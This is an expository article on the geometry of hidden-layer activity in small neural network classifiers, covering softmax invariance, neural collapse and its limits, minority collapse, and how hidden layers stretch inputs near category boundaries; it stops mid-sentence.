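# The geometry of hidden-layer activity in small networks trained to classify

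## Networks, hidden layers and categories: the background

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a small image, and returns a probability for each of K categories. It computes these probabilities through at least one hidden layer, a set of simple units that each compute one number from the input. The numbers for one input are its hidden activity, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Training changes the numbers and so moves the points. After training, the points for different inputs often form recognisable shapes, such as tight clusters, stretched regions and folds. The geometry of hidden-layer activity is the study of these shapes, why they arise and what they show about how a network sorts its inputs.

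### From an input to a set of probabilities

The smallest network of this kind has a single hidden layer. The input x is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel. Each hidden unit holds one weight per input number and one further number, the bias. It multiplies every input number by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Two activation functions matter most here. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any sum into the range between −1 and 1. With φ for the activation function, W for the table of weights and b for the biases, the hidden activity is

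h = φ(Wx + b).

The essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) breaks a tanh layer into three steps applied to the input space: a linear map by W, a shift by b, and then tanh along each axis separately. Only the tanh step is nonlinear, and without it the hidden layer and the layer after it would merge into one linear map.

The readout, a second linear map, then turns the hidden activity h into one score, or logit, per category. The logit for category k is z_k = v_k·h + c_k, where the readout vector v_k is a list of weights and c_k is a bias. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning implements the whole network in two lines of code, one for the hidden layer and one for the readout.

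Because the readout is linear, the boundary between any two categories is flat in hidden space: a line if there are two units, a plane if there are three. To classify without errors, the hidden layer must therefore place the categories so that flat cuts can separate them, a requirement that Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, make the starting point of their analysis. The 2014 essay has an example small enough to do on paper. The input is a single number. Category A holds the numbers between −1/3 and 1/3. Category B holds those between −1 and −2/3 and also those between 2/3 and 1. No single cut on the number line works, since B lies on both sides of A. Two hidden units are enough, one that switches on above −1/2 and one that switches on above 1/2. In ReLU form:

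h₁ = ReLU(x + 1/2), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1/2).

The left part of B lands entirely on the point (0, 0). Category A lands on the horizontal axis, between 1/6 and 5/6. The right part of B runs from (7/6, 1/6) to (3/2, 1/2). The score h₁ − 8h₂ − 0.1 is positive for all of A and negative for all of B, so a straight line separates the two categories. The layer maps every number between −1 and −2/3 to the same point, so these numbers cannot be recovered from the hidden activity. With tanh units in the same places, that interval would map to a short curve, with each number at a different point.

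The last step turns logits into probabilities. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

The results are positive and sum to 1. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that none of them reaches exactly 0 or 1. Dividing one probability by another cancels their shared denominator, which leaves p_i/p_j = e^(z_i − z_j). The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, known as the log-odds. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

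Training needs a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the training set by making many small adjustments to the weights and biases of both layers. The loss depends on the hidden points only through the network's output, so their arrangement is a by-product of reducing the output error.

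### Latent variables, and four counts that are easy to confuse

A 28 by 28 pixel image is a list of 784 numbers, and so a point in a 784-dimensional space. If every image in a set shows the same white disc on a black background, the disc's horizontal and vertical positions are enough to determine each image. These positions are the latent variables, the few underlying quantities that generated the inputs, and their number is d = 2. As the disc moves gradually to the right, the image traces a continuous curve through the 784-dimensional space. The 2014 essay makes the same point about changes in an object's size or in the lighting.

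If the categories are "left half" and "right half", the label depends on only one latent variable, the disc's horizontal position. The task does not determine whether the hidden layer also keeps the disc's height, which is irrelevant to the label.

Latent variables are not unique either. The square of the disc's distance from the left edge would describe the images as well as the distance itself does. More generally, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) note in *Category learning in deep neural networks* that any smooth, reversible change of the underlying coordinates gives an equivalent description. Someone who only receives the data does not know which variables the experimenter used to build it.

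An experimenter can vary input size, hidden width, the number of categories and the number of latent variables, d, independently. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) varied d in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. The study placed ten category centres at random in a space of chosen dimension d, rotated that space into a 32-dimensional input space, and scattered 5,000 training inputs around each centre. A network with 32 hidden units then learned the ten categories. Because the scatter fills all 32 input directions, d here means the number of directions that bear on the category. With natural data, an experimenter cannot set d and can only estimate it. This is the case for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units in *Not all solutions are created equal*.

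| | Disc images, left or right | Bonnasse-Gahot's test case | Braun and colleagues' digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input size | 784 | 32 | 784 |
| Hidden width (N) | free choice | 32 | 1,024 |
| Categories (K) | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Latent variables (d) | 2 | set by the experimenter | unknown |

The dimension of the hidden activity depends on how the points are arranged, so it needs its own measures rather than any of these counts.

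### What cross-entropy rewards

Categories can overlap, so that the same input sometimes has one label and sometimes another. In Bonnasse-Gahot's test case, the ten clouds of points overlap by design, and the network classified about 71% of new inputs correctly. For such data, the best output is the posterior, which is the probability of each category given the input. Cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the network outputs exactly these probabilities.

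Suppose that 70% of the discs at one position carry the label "right". If the network outputs a probability q for "right" at that position, its average loss there is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). An output of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693, and an overconfident 0.9 gives 0.765. The minimum, 0.611, is at q = 0.7, where the logits differ by log(7/3), about 0.85. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal give the general version, in which cross-entropy averaged over the data equals a constant (the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the network's output, which is zero only when the two agree. Training can reduce only the divergence. *Introducing Conceptual Geological Information into Bayesian Tomographic Imaging* (2022) credits Richard and Lippmann with proving the result in 1991, for squared error as well as cross-entropy, on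 the condition that the network has enough adjustable weights.

When the categories do not overlap, the posterior is 0 or 1 everywhere, and softmax cannot output either value. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit equals the output probability minus the target probability, as *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives in its appendix. At the disc position above, the average slope is q − 0.7, so training stops changing the logits when q reaches 0.7. If every disc there is labelled "right", the slope is q − 1, which is never zero, so training keeps pushing towards larger logits.

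*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out how fast this happens for a linear classifier without a hidden layer. If some flat cut separates the training data, the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. After t steps of gradient descent, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, while the length of the weight vector has grown only as log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss shrinks about a thousandfold and the weights only double. Their direction very slowly approaches that of the cut with the widest margin between the categories. The proof extends to several categories, but it covers networks with hidden layers only in a restricted setting where a single layer of weights is trained. It is best read as a guide to how logits behave late in training. Neural collapse, in which each category's points shrink towards a single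 point, also appears at that stage.

Whether categories overlap depends on the whole distribution of inputs, but a training set is a finite list. As long as no input occurs twice with different labels, a wide enough network can classify every training example correctly even when the categories overlap. On the training set it then behaves as in the separable case, and its outputs can become much closer to 0 or 1 than the posterior probabilities are. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal avoid this problem by considering the limit of a very large training set. Claims that a network "outputs the posterior" depend on that limit, or on stopping training early or penalising large weights.

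### How much of the hidden activity reaches the output

Adding the same number a to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e^a, which cancels. No other change to the logits does this, since the probabilities determine the log-odds, which are the differences between logits. The output therefore depends on only K − 1 independent differences among the K logits.

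This puts a limit on the hidden layer too. The output depends only on the differences

z_i − z_K = (v_i − v_K)·h + (c_i − c_K), for i = 1 to K − 1,

so hidden activity affects the probabilities only along the directions v_i − v_K. There are at most K − 1 independent ones, and fewer if the layer has fewer units than that. If a point moves at right angles to all of them, every probability stays exactly where it was. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, note the companion fact about the weights: adding one and the same vector to every readout vector changes no probability. A readout vector on its own therefore says little about which directions matter, and one has to look at differences.

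With K = 2, only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output, and softmax reduces to the logistic function of a single number, p₁ = 1/(1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)). Suppose there are three hidden units, with readout vectors v₁ = (1, 2, 0) and v₂ = (−1, 2, 0) and no biases. The difference between the vectors is (2, 0, 0), so only unit 1 affects p₁. At h = (0.5, 3, 7) the logits are 6.5 and 5.5, and p₁ is 0.73. At h = (0.5, 0, 0) they are 0.5 and −0.5, and p₁ is again 0.73. Unit 3 has no effect because its readout weights are zero. Unit 2 has the largest readout weights, but it has no effect on p₁ because it changes both logits equally. In the disc task, such a unit could encode the height of the disc. An observer could then read the height perfectly from the layer's activity, even though the network's answers would not depend on it.

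With K = 3 categories, the probabilities depend on two directions in the hidden layer. Suppose each of three hidden units feeds a different logit with weight 1, so that the logits equal the activities. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at both h = (2, 1, 0) and h = (7, 6, 5), because moving along the direction (1, 1, 1) has no effect on them. They depend only on where a point falls on the plane perpendicular to that direction. On this plane the three categories occupy equal wedges that meet where all the activities are equal. A layer with two units could still supply both directions, but with one unit all the points would lie along a single line.

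In a wide hidden layer, activity can vary in most directions without affecting the output. The digit network of Braun and colleagues has 1,024 units and ten categories, which leaves at least 1,015 independent directions of this kind. They adjusted the trained network until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images, taken together, looked like a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set. Keeping the predicted digit is a looser condition than keeping the probabilities, but they also list changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weight. They found that these changes alone can make the similarities between hidden points stop reflecting the task.

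Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce arbitrary arrangements of hidden activity. For linear networks with one hidden layer, Braun and colleagues proved that among all the weights that fit the data best, those with the smallest total size have hidden activities whose pairwise similarities are fully determined by the data. In the digit networks, most output-preserving changes made test error rise faster when Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights. A preference for small weights, or for weights that are robust to noise, could therefore determine an arrangement that the loss alone does not. Lee and Kondor prove a stronger kind of uniqueness, in which two networks with identical logits must have hidden activities related by an invertible linear map, but their theorem requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, and small classifiers usually have fewer.

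The output therefore does not determine the geometry, so the points have to be examined directly. Where does training put them relative to their own category and to the others? How many dimensions do they fill, given that K − 1 limits only the number of dimensions that can affect the probabilities? Do they preserve the latent variables, including those not needed to predict the labels, such as the height of the disc? And when a variable can be read from the hidden activity, does the network use it?

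## How activity gathers around one point per category

When a classifier trains for long enough, its last hidden layer often maps all training inputs with the same label to nearly the same point, and the K points, one per label, are evenly spread out. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured this state in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and named it neural collapse. The terminal phase begins when the network first classifies every training example correctly. From then on, the training error stays at zero while the cross-entropy loss keeps falling.

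### Four properties and how to measure them

Write μ_k for the class mean of category k, μ_G for the average of the K class means, and m_k = μ_k − μ_G for the centred class mean. Neural collapse consists of four trends:

- The spread within each category shrinks towards zero, so each training input's activity approaches its class mean.
- The centred class means approach a simplex arrangement, with equal lengths and the same angle between every pair.
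- Each readout vector lines up with the centred mean of its own category, up to one shared scale factor.
- The network's answer becomes the category whose class mean is nearest to the hidden point.

Papyan and colleagues looked for these trends in 480 trained image classifiers, covering three families of deep networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven standard datasets, and found them throughout. The trends concern the last hidden layer, which feeds the readout.

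The usual measure of shrinking compares the spread of activities within categories to the spread between them. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, write it as Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K, where K is the number of categories. Σ_W is the covariance of the activities around their own category means, Σ_B is the covariance of the category means around μ_G, and Σ_B⁺ inverts Σ_B in the directions where the means differ. With a single hidden unit, the measure is the variance within categories divided by the variance between them, then divided by K. If category A has activities 1.9 and 2.1 and category B has −1.9 and −2.1, the variance within categories is 0.01, the variance between them is 4, and the measure is 0.01/4/2 = 0.00125.

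*CÆNL* (2026) points out that a small ratio doesn't establish the other trends. Three class means at 0, 1 and 2 along a line can have no spread around them and still be nothing like a simplex. The ratio also depends heavily on the dataset. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the 2020 measurements put it at about 10⁻⁴ for MNIST digits but above 1 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, even with only 600 training images per category. On ImageNet, the inputs of one category still scattered more widely than the class means, so the trend toward collapse was far from complete.

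Papyan and colleagues prove that shrinking spread and the simplex arrangement together imply alignment and nearest-mean classification. One way to see why is that, once each category occupies a single point, the readout is a linear classifier on K separable points and approaches the widest-margin solution of Soudry and colleagues. For a symmetric set of points that solution has the same symmetry, so each readout vector points along its own centred mean. The nearest-mean rule then comes from expanding a square. If h is the hidden activity measured from μ_G,

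‖h − m_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2m_k·h + ‖m_k‖².

The first and last terms are the same for every category, so the category with the smallest distance has the largest m_k·h. When the readout vectors line up with the means, that category also has the largest logit.

### The angle between class means

Centring fixes the angle. The K centred means add up to zero, because subtracting an average from K vectors leaves nothing over. Suppose that they all have length L and that every pair has the same cosine c. The dot product of m₁ with the whole sum is

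0 = m₁·(m₁ + … + m_K) = L² + (K − 1)L²c,

so c = −1/(K − 1).

With K = 2, the means are m and −m, at opposite ends of a line. With K = 3, they can be (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), where each pair has a dot product of −1/2. With K = 4, a convenient choice is (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each vector has squared length 3 and each pair has dot product −1, so the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/3.

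| Categories (K) | Cosine | Angle | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° | ends of a line segment |
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° | equilateral triangle |
| 4 | −1/3 | 109.5° | regular tetrahedron |
| 10 | −1/9 | 96.4° | simplex in nine dimensions |

The simplex keeps the closest pair of K equal-length vectors as far apart as possible. The squared length of a sum of K unit vectors equals K plus the sum of the cosines over all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1), and the simplex gives every pair exactly that value.

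A ReLU layer can produce these angles even though its activities are never negative, because the angles are measured after centring, which subtracts the average of the class means from each one. Before centring, the class means are at most 90° apart, since two vectors without negative entries have a dot product of zero or more. Take three class means (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which are at right angles to each other. Their average is (1, 1, 1), and subtracting it gives (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). These have squared length 6 and pairwise dot products of −3, so the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120°, as the simplex requires. For K orthogonal means of length a, centring gives dot products of −a²/K and squared lengths of a²(1 − 1/K), so the cosine is −1/(K − 1). *Position* (2025) also describes the simplex as orthogonal vectors with the global mean projected out. Its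 example is a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where the activities converge to ten orthogonal vectors.

When activities have no negative entries, orthogonal means are also the farthest apart for given lengths, because the squared distance between two activities is ‖h₁‖² + ‖h₂‖² − 2h₁·h₂ and the dot product cannot be below zero. However, non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both, so K orthogonal means need at least K units, one more than the K − 1 dimensions of the simplex. Two ReLU units can still represent three categories as a simplex if the whole triangle shifts into the positive quadrant, but the activities are then longer for the same separation.

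### A model that leaves out the inputs

The standard explanation of why training should find this arrangement comes from a simplified model that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced. A network with very many weights can put its training points almost anywhere. The unconstrained-features model takes this to the extreme: it drops the input and the hidden-layer weights, and gradient descent adjusts the hidden activity of each training example directly, along with the readout. A common version adds weight decay, a penalty on squared size that keeps the numbers small. With M training examples, the quantity to minimise is

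average cross-entropy + (λ/2)(sum of squared readout weights + sum of squared activities).

With the readout fixed, each example's contribution to the total loss depends only on its activity and label. This contribution has a single minimum because the cross-entropy is convex in the activity and the penalty is strictly convex. Examples with the same label have the same minimum, so their activities end up at the same point and the spread within each category disappears.

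Alignment comes from the slope at that point. Setting the slope to zero for an example of category y gives

λM h = v_y − (p₁v₁ + … + p_K v_K),

where v_k is the readout vector and p_k the output probability for category k. Suppose that the readout vectors sum to zero and that the K − 1 wrong categories share the remaining probability equally. The right-hand side then simplifies to (1 − p_y)·K/(K − 1)·v_y, so h points along v_y. The equal angles come from the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy rises faster when a margin shrinks than it falls when a margin grows by the same amount, so at a given total size an uneven arrangement costs more than an even one. This last step is only a sketch, but full proofs exist. As *CÆNL* summarises one of them, the global minima have the simplex structure and every other critical point is a strict saddle, a place where some direction still leads downhill. Gradient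 descent then has no poor local minimum to settle in.

Later work has extended the result and found its limits. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, report that Súkeník and colleagues proved in 2025 that collapse is globally optimal in regularised ResNets and transformers, not only in models that treat the activities as free variables. A proof about the optimum does not show that ordinary training reaches it. When several more layers follow the free activities, the simplex may not even be optimal. *CÆNL* cites work that found regimes where lower-dimensional arrangements have a lower loss than collapse in every layer.

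Some direct evidence on the role of weight decay comes from a related task, regression. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained networks to predict continuous quantities, such as the joint torques of a simulated robot. With little or no weight decay, the last layer's activity did not collapse. With slightly more, it fell almost entirely into a flat subspace with one dimension per predicted quantity. Dropout (switching off random units during training) and extra depth could also cause this collapse under mild or zero weight decay. In these tasks, collapse went with higher error on new data.

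The model's largest omission is the input data. The quantity above does not include x, so the optimum depends only on the labels. The model therefore predicts that a category of near-identical discs, a category that mixes aeroplanes with dogs, and categories assigned at random would all collapse equally well. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 random-labelling experiment by Zhu and colleagues as support for this surprising prediction. Mixon and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot predict anything about a new input, because it defines activities only for training examples.

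Overlapping categories also hinder collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) includes noise-free labels among the conditions that usually go with collapse. In the disc example, the posterior for "right" might be 0.7 at one position and 0.99 at another. If every "right" disc landed on one point, the network would output the same probability for all of them, so it could not both collapse exactly and give accurate posteriors. A network can collapse on such data only by memorising a finite training set.

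### Where small networks depart from the simplex

A network with one hidden layer cannot place its points freely. In the number-line example, category B lies on both sides of category A. With one input number, x, each hidden unit's output can only rise, only fall, or stay flat as x increases. Going from the left part of B to the right part therefore changes every unit's output by at least as much as going only as far as A, so the two parts of B are always at least as far apart as the left part of B is from A. Adding hidden units or training longer cannot bring the two parts of B together while keeping A away from them.

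The two-unit ReLU solution classifies this data perfectly, but a nearest-mean rule applied to its hidden activity would not. If the inputs are spread evenly, the mean of class A is (1/2, 0) and the mean of class B is (2/3, 1/6). The left part of B is at (0, 0), which is 0.50 from A's mean and 0.69 from B's, so the rule would assign all of it to A.

Adding two hidden layers removes the obstacle. Let s = h₁ − 8h₂ − 0.1, which is positive on A and negative on B. A second hidden layer with the single unit u = ReLU(−s) gives 0 for all of A and at least 0.1 for all of B. A third with the single unit ReLU(1 − 10u) gives exactly 1 for A and exactly 0 for B, so the network has collapsed completely by its third hidden layer.

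In shallow networks, then, whether collapse can occur depends on the data. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, include the inputs in their analysis of shallow ReLU networks. According to *CÆNL*, they conclude that collapse depends on both the architecture and the data's signal-to-noise ratio. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies "orthogonally separable" data, where inputs in the same category have positive dot products with each other and inputs in different categories do not. The number-line data violate this condition because B contains both −1 and 1.

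Width also limits the arrangement, since a simplex for five categories needs four dimensions and two hidden units provide only two. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) works out what should replace the simplex when the readout vectors all have the same length. It is the arrangement that maximizes the smallest distance from any vector to the convex hull of the others (the region they enclose). In two dimensions with vectors of length 1, three categories form a triangle with a distance of 1.5, and four form a square with a distance of 1. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) covers N + 2 to 2N categories for N units, which for two units means exactly four, so it does not cover five. The arrangement for five categories in the plane can still be worked out by hand, and it is a regular pentagon with a distance of 1 − cos 72° = 0.69. Neighbouring categories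 are then 72° apart and all other pairs 144°. With ReLU units the pentagon also has to shift into the positive quadrant.

A network can lose the simplex and still classify almost as accurately. In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) randomly projected the 768 final activities of a 100-category image classifier onto 64 dimensions and fitted a new readout. A simplex for 100 categories needs 99 dimensions, so it could not survive the projection, yet accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.3%. This shows that 64 dimensions are enough to separate the categories, but because the network had learned its features at full width, it doesn't show whether training in 64 dimensions would have found the same features.

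Unbalanced categories break the symmetry in another way, which the unconstrained-features model makes easy to calculate. Suppose two rare categories have n training examples each, and that the network already tells them apart from everything else but not from each other. Separating them takes a new direction, along which the two readout vectors are +w and −w and the activities +a and −a. The gap between their logits is 2wa. The penalty is λ(w² + na²), and the cheapest way to reach a given product s = wa costs 2λs√n. The total to minimise is

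(2n/M) log(1 + e^(−2s)) + 2λs√n.

At s = 0 its slope is −2n/M + 2λ√n. Separating the two categories reduces the objective only if this slope is negative, which means n > (λM)². With M = 1,000 examples and λ = 0.005, the threshold is 25. Two categories with 20 examples each would share a single point, and the network would give each of them a probability of one half. This merging is called minority collapse. The exact threshold applies only to the simplified model, because real networks are trained with a penalty on shared weights, not on each example's activity.

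For most networks, training also stops before any of these end states. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is gradual and starts before the training error reaches zero, and *MahaVar* (2026) adds that completing it takes prolonged training after that point. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) finds that the spread within categories shrinks on a schedule independent of when the training loss converges, so the loss is a poor guide to how far collapse has progressed. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) trained eleven networks on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and measured the participation ratio of their final activity, which is roughly the number of directions that carry the spread. The ratio is 9 for a complete ten-category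 simplex. It was between 1.9 and 4.2 for these networks, whose accuracies ranged from 84.0% to 95.3%. An accurate classifier can thus be far from a full simplex, although the more accurate networks in this group tended to have higher ratios.

The evidence on new inputs is more contested. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet that collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images did not collapse on test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training set went with worse test results. The original team said in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) that they do observe collapse on test data, but at a much slower rate. Both reports may be right, since a slow trend can still leave test points scattered when training ends. More data should narrow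 the gap. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* bounds the difference between the spread on training data and the spread over the whole population. The bound falls with the square root of the number of examples per category, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. In Hong and Ling's analysis, however, tight training clusters can still come with poor predictions when the signal is weak.

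A simplex has equal angles between categories, so it puts cats as far from dogs as from lorries. Categories that resemble one another test whether training produces this arrangement. Yang and colleagues tried the extreme case by randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 category in two, which gave 20 labels, with only the labels distinguishing the two halves of a category. Early in training, the activities moved toward ten clusters. By the end they had separated further according to the 20 labels, but the two halves of each original category were still closer to each other than to the rest. The final arrangement therefore still reflected similarities between the inputs, which a symmetric simplex would not.

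### What survives inside a cluster

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment to test whether collapse erases the differences between inputs that share a label. They merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into five, pairing them without regard to meaning: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with lorries. They then trained a ResNet on only the five merged labels.

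Merged labels give a network no direct reason to keep the categories in each pair apart. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss for detailed labels into the loss for merged labels plus a term for mistakes inside each merged category. If a network gives a dog picture a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "aeroplane", the detailed loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51. The merged loss is −log 0.9 = 0.11. The remaining 0.41 (the parts are rounded) comes from confusing the dog with an aeroplane, and training on merged labels leaves it out.

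The ResNet collapsed by the standard measures, as the spread around the five merged means shrank and the means approached a simplex. Yet inside each cluster, the two original categories still formed separate groups. Long after the training error had reached zero, the average squared distance between the activities for two dogs was smaller than that between the activities for a dog and an aeroplane, and the grouping was still visible after 1,000 epochs. The activities had begun to group by original category early in training, before the merged labels pulled each pair of categories together.

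To see how much of the original labelling was left, Yang and colleagues reduced the activities in each merged category to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. They split the result into two clusters with the k-means algorithm and used the cluster numbers as reconstructed labels. A linear classifier fitted to the full hidden activity with these labels reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-category test set, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The researchers did use some outside knowledge, since they assumed that each merged category has two parts and matched clusters to category names in whichever way scored best. Neither the assumption nor the matching could produce such accuracy if the hidden activity did not already contain the two groups.

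The ratio of variances can therefore be small even when the original categories remain almost completely distinguishable. The ratio compares the spread within a cluster with the distances between clusters, so a difference between dogs and aeroplanes in the same cluster can be consistent but too small to raise the ratio much. If all dogs lie at 2.001 along some direction and all aeroplanes at 1.999, the ratio is close to zero, yet a cut at 2 separates them without error. The difference would disappear at exact collapse, but training for any finite time can stop short of that.

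The structure that survives within a category depends on how much the inputs merged under its label differ. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories in 20 official groups of similar things, and Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet on the group labels. Bicycles and motorcycles ended up mixed together, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses, pickup trucks and trains remained distinct from the bicycles and motorcycles. When the researchers grouped the same 100 categories at random, the members of each group separated much more clearly. The surviving structure thus reflects similarities among the inputs as the network processes them, and if the network processes all of a category's inputs alike, their activity may collapse to a single point.

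Whether the inputs leave a trace in the clusters also depends on the architecture. DenseNet behaved like ResNet, but VGG's merged pairs were indistinguishable almost from the beginning, as neural collapse predicts. Yang and colleagues could not explain this exception. The learning rate and weight decay also affected how strong the trace was.

A version of the result has been proved for a network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four well-separated Gaussian clouds, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1, and training adjusts only the hidden layer while every readout weight stays at 1. After a certain number of steps, two points from the same cloud are much closer in hidden space than two points from different clouds with the same label. The hidden weights come to correlate more with the centres of the clouds than with the noise in individual examples. The proof requires an input dimension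 far larger than the cube of the number of examples, and it covers a period when the hidden activities are still small. It explains how the separation arises but does not establish whether it lasts through the terminal phase.

Yang and colleagues tested small networks under less restrictive conditions. They trained a network with 512 inputs and 512 hidden units for 1,000 steps on eight Gaussian clouds of 500 points each, merged in pairs. They then divided the average squared distance between the two clouds of a pair by the average squared distance inside a cloud. A ratio near 1 means that no structure survives within the pair. The ratio grew with the distance between the clouds and the number of inputs and hidden units. Weight decay made no difference in these experiments, although it drives each label to a single point in the unconstrained-features model.

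## How space stretches near the boundary between categories

One way to study a hidden layer is to change an input gradually and track the layer's activity. Suppose a network is trained to classify images by which half contains a white disc, and the disc is then moved from left to right in equal steps. A step near the middle of the image often moves the hidden activity much further than a step near either edge, so the layer stretches the disc's path near the category boundary and compresses it deep inside each category.

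### From colour perception to small networks

Psychologists knew of this pattern in people, called categorical perception, before anyone looked for it in networks. Two wavelengths of light on either side of the border between yellow and green look more different than two yellows that are equally far apart. For colour, the effect is probably mostly inborn, but experiments with artificial stimuli also produced it through learning alone.

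Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, tested whether a small network would develop categorical perception. They used eight "lines" of different lengths, each coded as eight numbers. Line 4 was 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 in one code and 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 in another, and variants of these two brought the total to six codes. They first trained a network to reproduce its input and measured the distance between the hidden activities for every pair of lines. They then added a second task, naming lines 1 to 4 one thing and lines 5 to 8 another, and measured the distances again. Under all six codes, lines with the same name moved closer together, lines with different names moved further apart, or both.

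The effect persisted with 12 hidden units, more than the number of inputs, so a narrow layer did not cause it. A weaker form appeared as soon as a network could separate the two categories. However, when Harnad and colleagues compared separately trained networks instead of the same network before and after it learned the categories, the effect was much weaker and some codes did not show it. Part of the original result therefore depended on starting from a network that had already spread the lines out.

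A follow-up, *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (1995), repeated the experiment with twelve lines in three categories. Distances changed most near the two boundaries. The paper's explanation is that training pushes each hidden point with a force that falls off exponentially with its distance from the separating plane. Cross-entropy has a similar effect, because the loss is nearly flat once a point is well inside its category, so further training barely moves the point.

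### Measuring the stretch at one point

These simulations compared pairs from a handful of inputs. To measure the stretch at a single point on a continuum, let one latent variable x generate the inputs and write h(x) for the hidden activity. If x changes by a small amount dx, the activity moves a distance √g(x)·dx, where

g(x) = (dh₁/dx)² + … + (dh_N/dx)².

This g is called the pullback metric because it carries distances in hidden space back to the latent variable. Its square root is the local stretching. For a single unit h = tanh(2x), the stretching is the slope, 2(1 − h²), which is 2 at x = 0 and about 0.14 at x = 1. A step of 0.01 in x therefore changes the unit's activity by about 0.02 near x = 0 and about 0.0014 near x = 1.

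*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) gives a small example of this effect. A tanh network with one hidden layer was trained to classify points on a circle, given as (cos θ, sin θ), by whether they lie in the upper or lower half. Its hidden layer stretched the circle around the angles where the label changes.

A network can classify accurately without its stretching peaking at the boundaries. The two-unit ReLU layer for the number-line categories, h₁ = ReLU(x + 1/2) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1/2), classifies every input correctly. Its stretching is 0 below −1/2, 1 between −1/2 and 1/2, and √2 above 1/2, so there is no peak at either place where the label changes.

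With two latent variables, the stretching can differ by direction, so the metric becomes a 2 by 2 matrix G. In the form that Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, use, its entries are

G₁₁ = ∂₁h·∂₁h, G₁₂ = G₂₁ = ∂₁h·∂₂h, G₂₂ = ∂₂h·∂₂h,

where ∂₁h is the rate at which the activity changes with the first variable. A small change (a, b) moves the activity by a squared distance of a²G₁₁ + 2abG₁₂ + b²G₂₂. The middle term vanishes when the two variables move the activity at right angles to each other. Suppose that in the disc task G₁₁ = 4, G₂₂ = 1/4 and G₁₂ = 0 at the centre of the image. The layer then doubles a small horizontal step and halves a vertical one.

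The matrix also determines how much the layer magnifies small areas, by a factor of √(det G). Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, used this factor to compare random and trained networks. For one hidden layer, the metric on the input space is, up to a constant,

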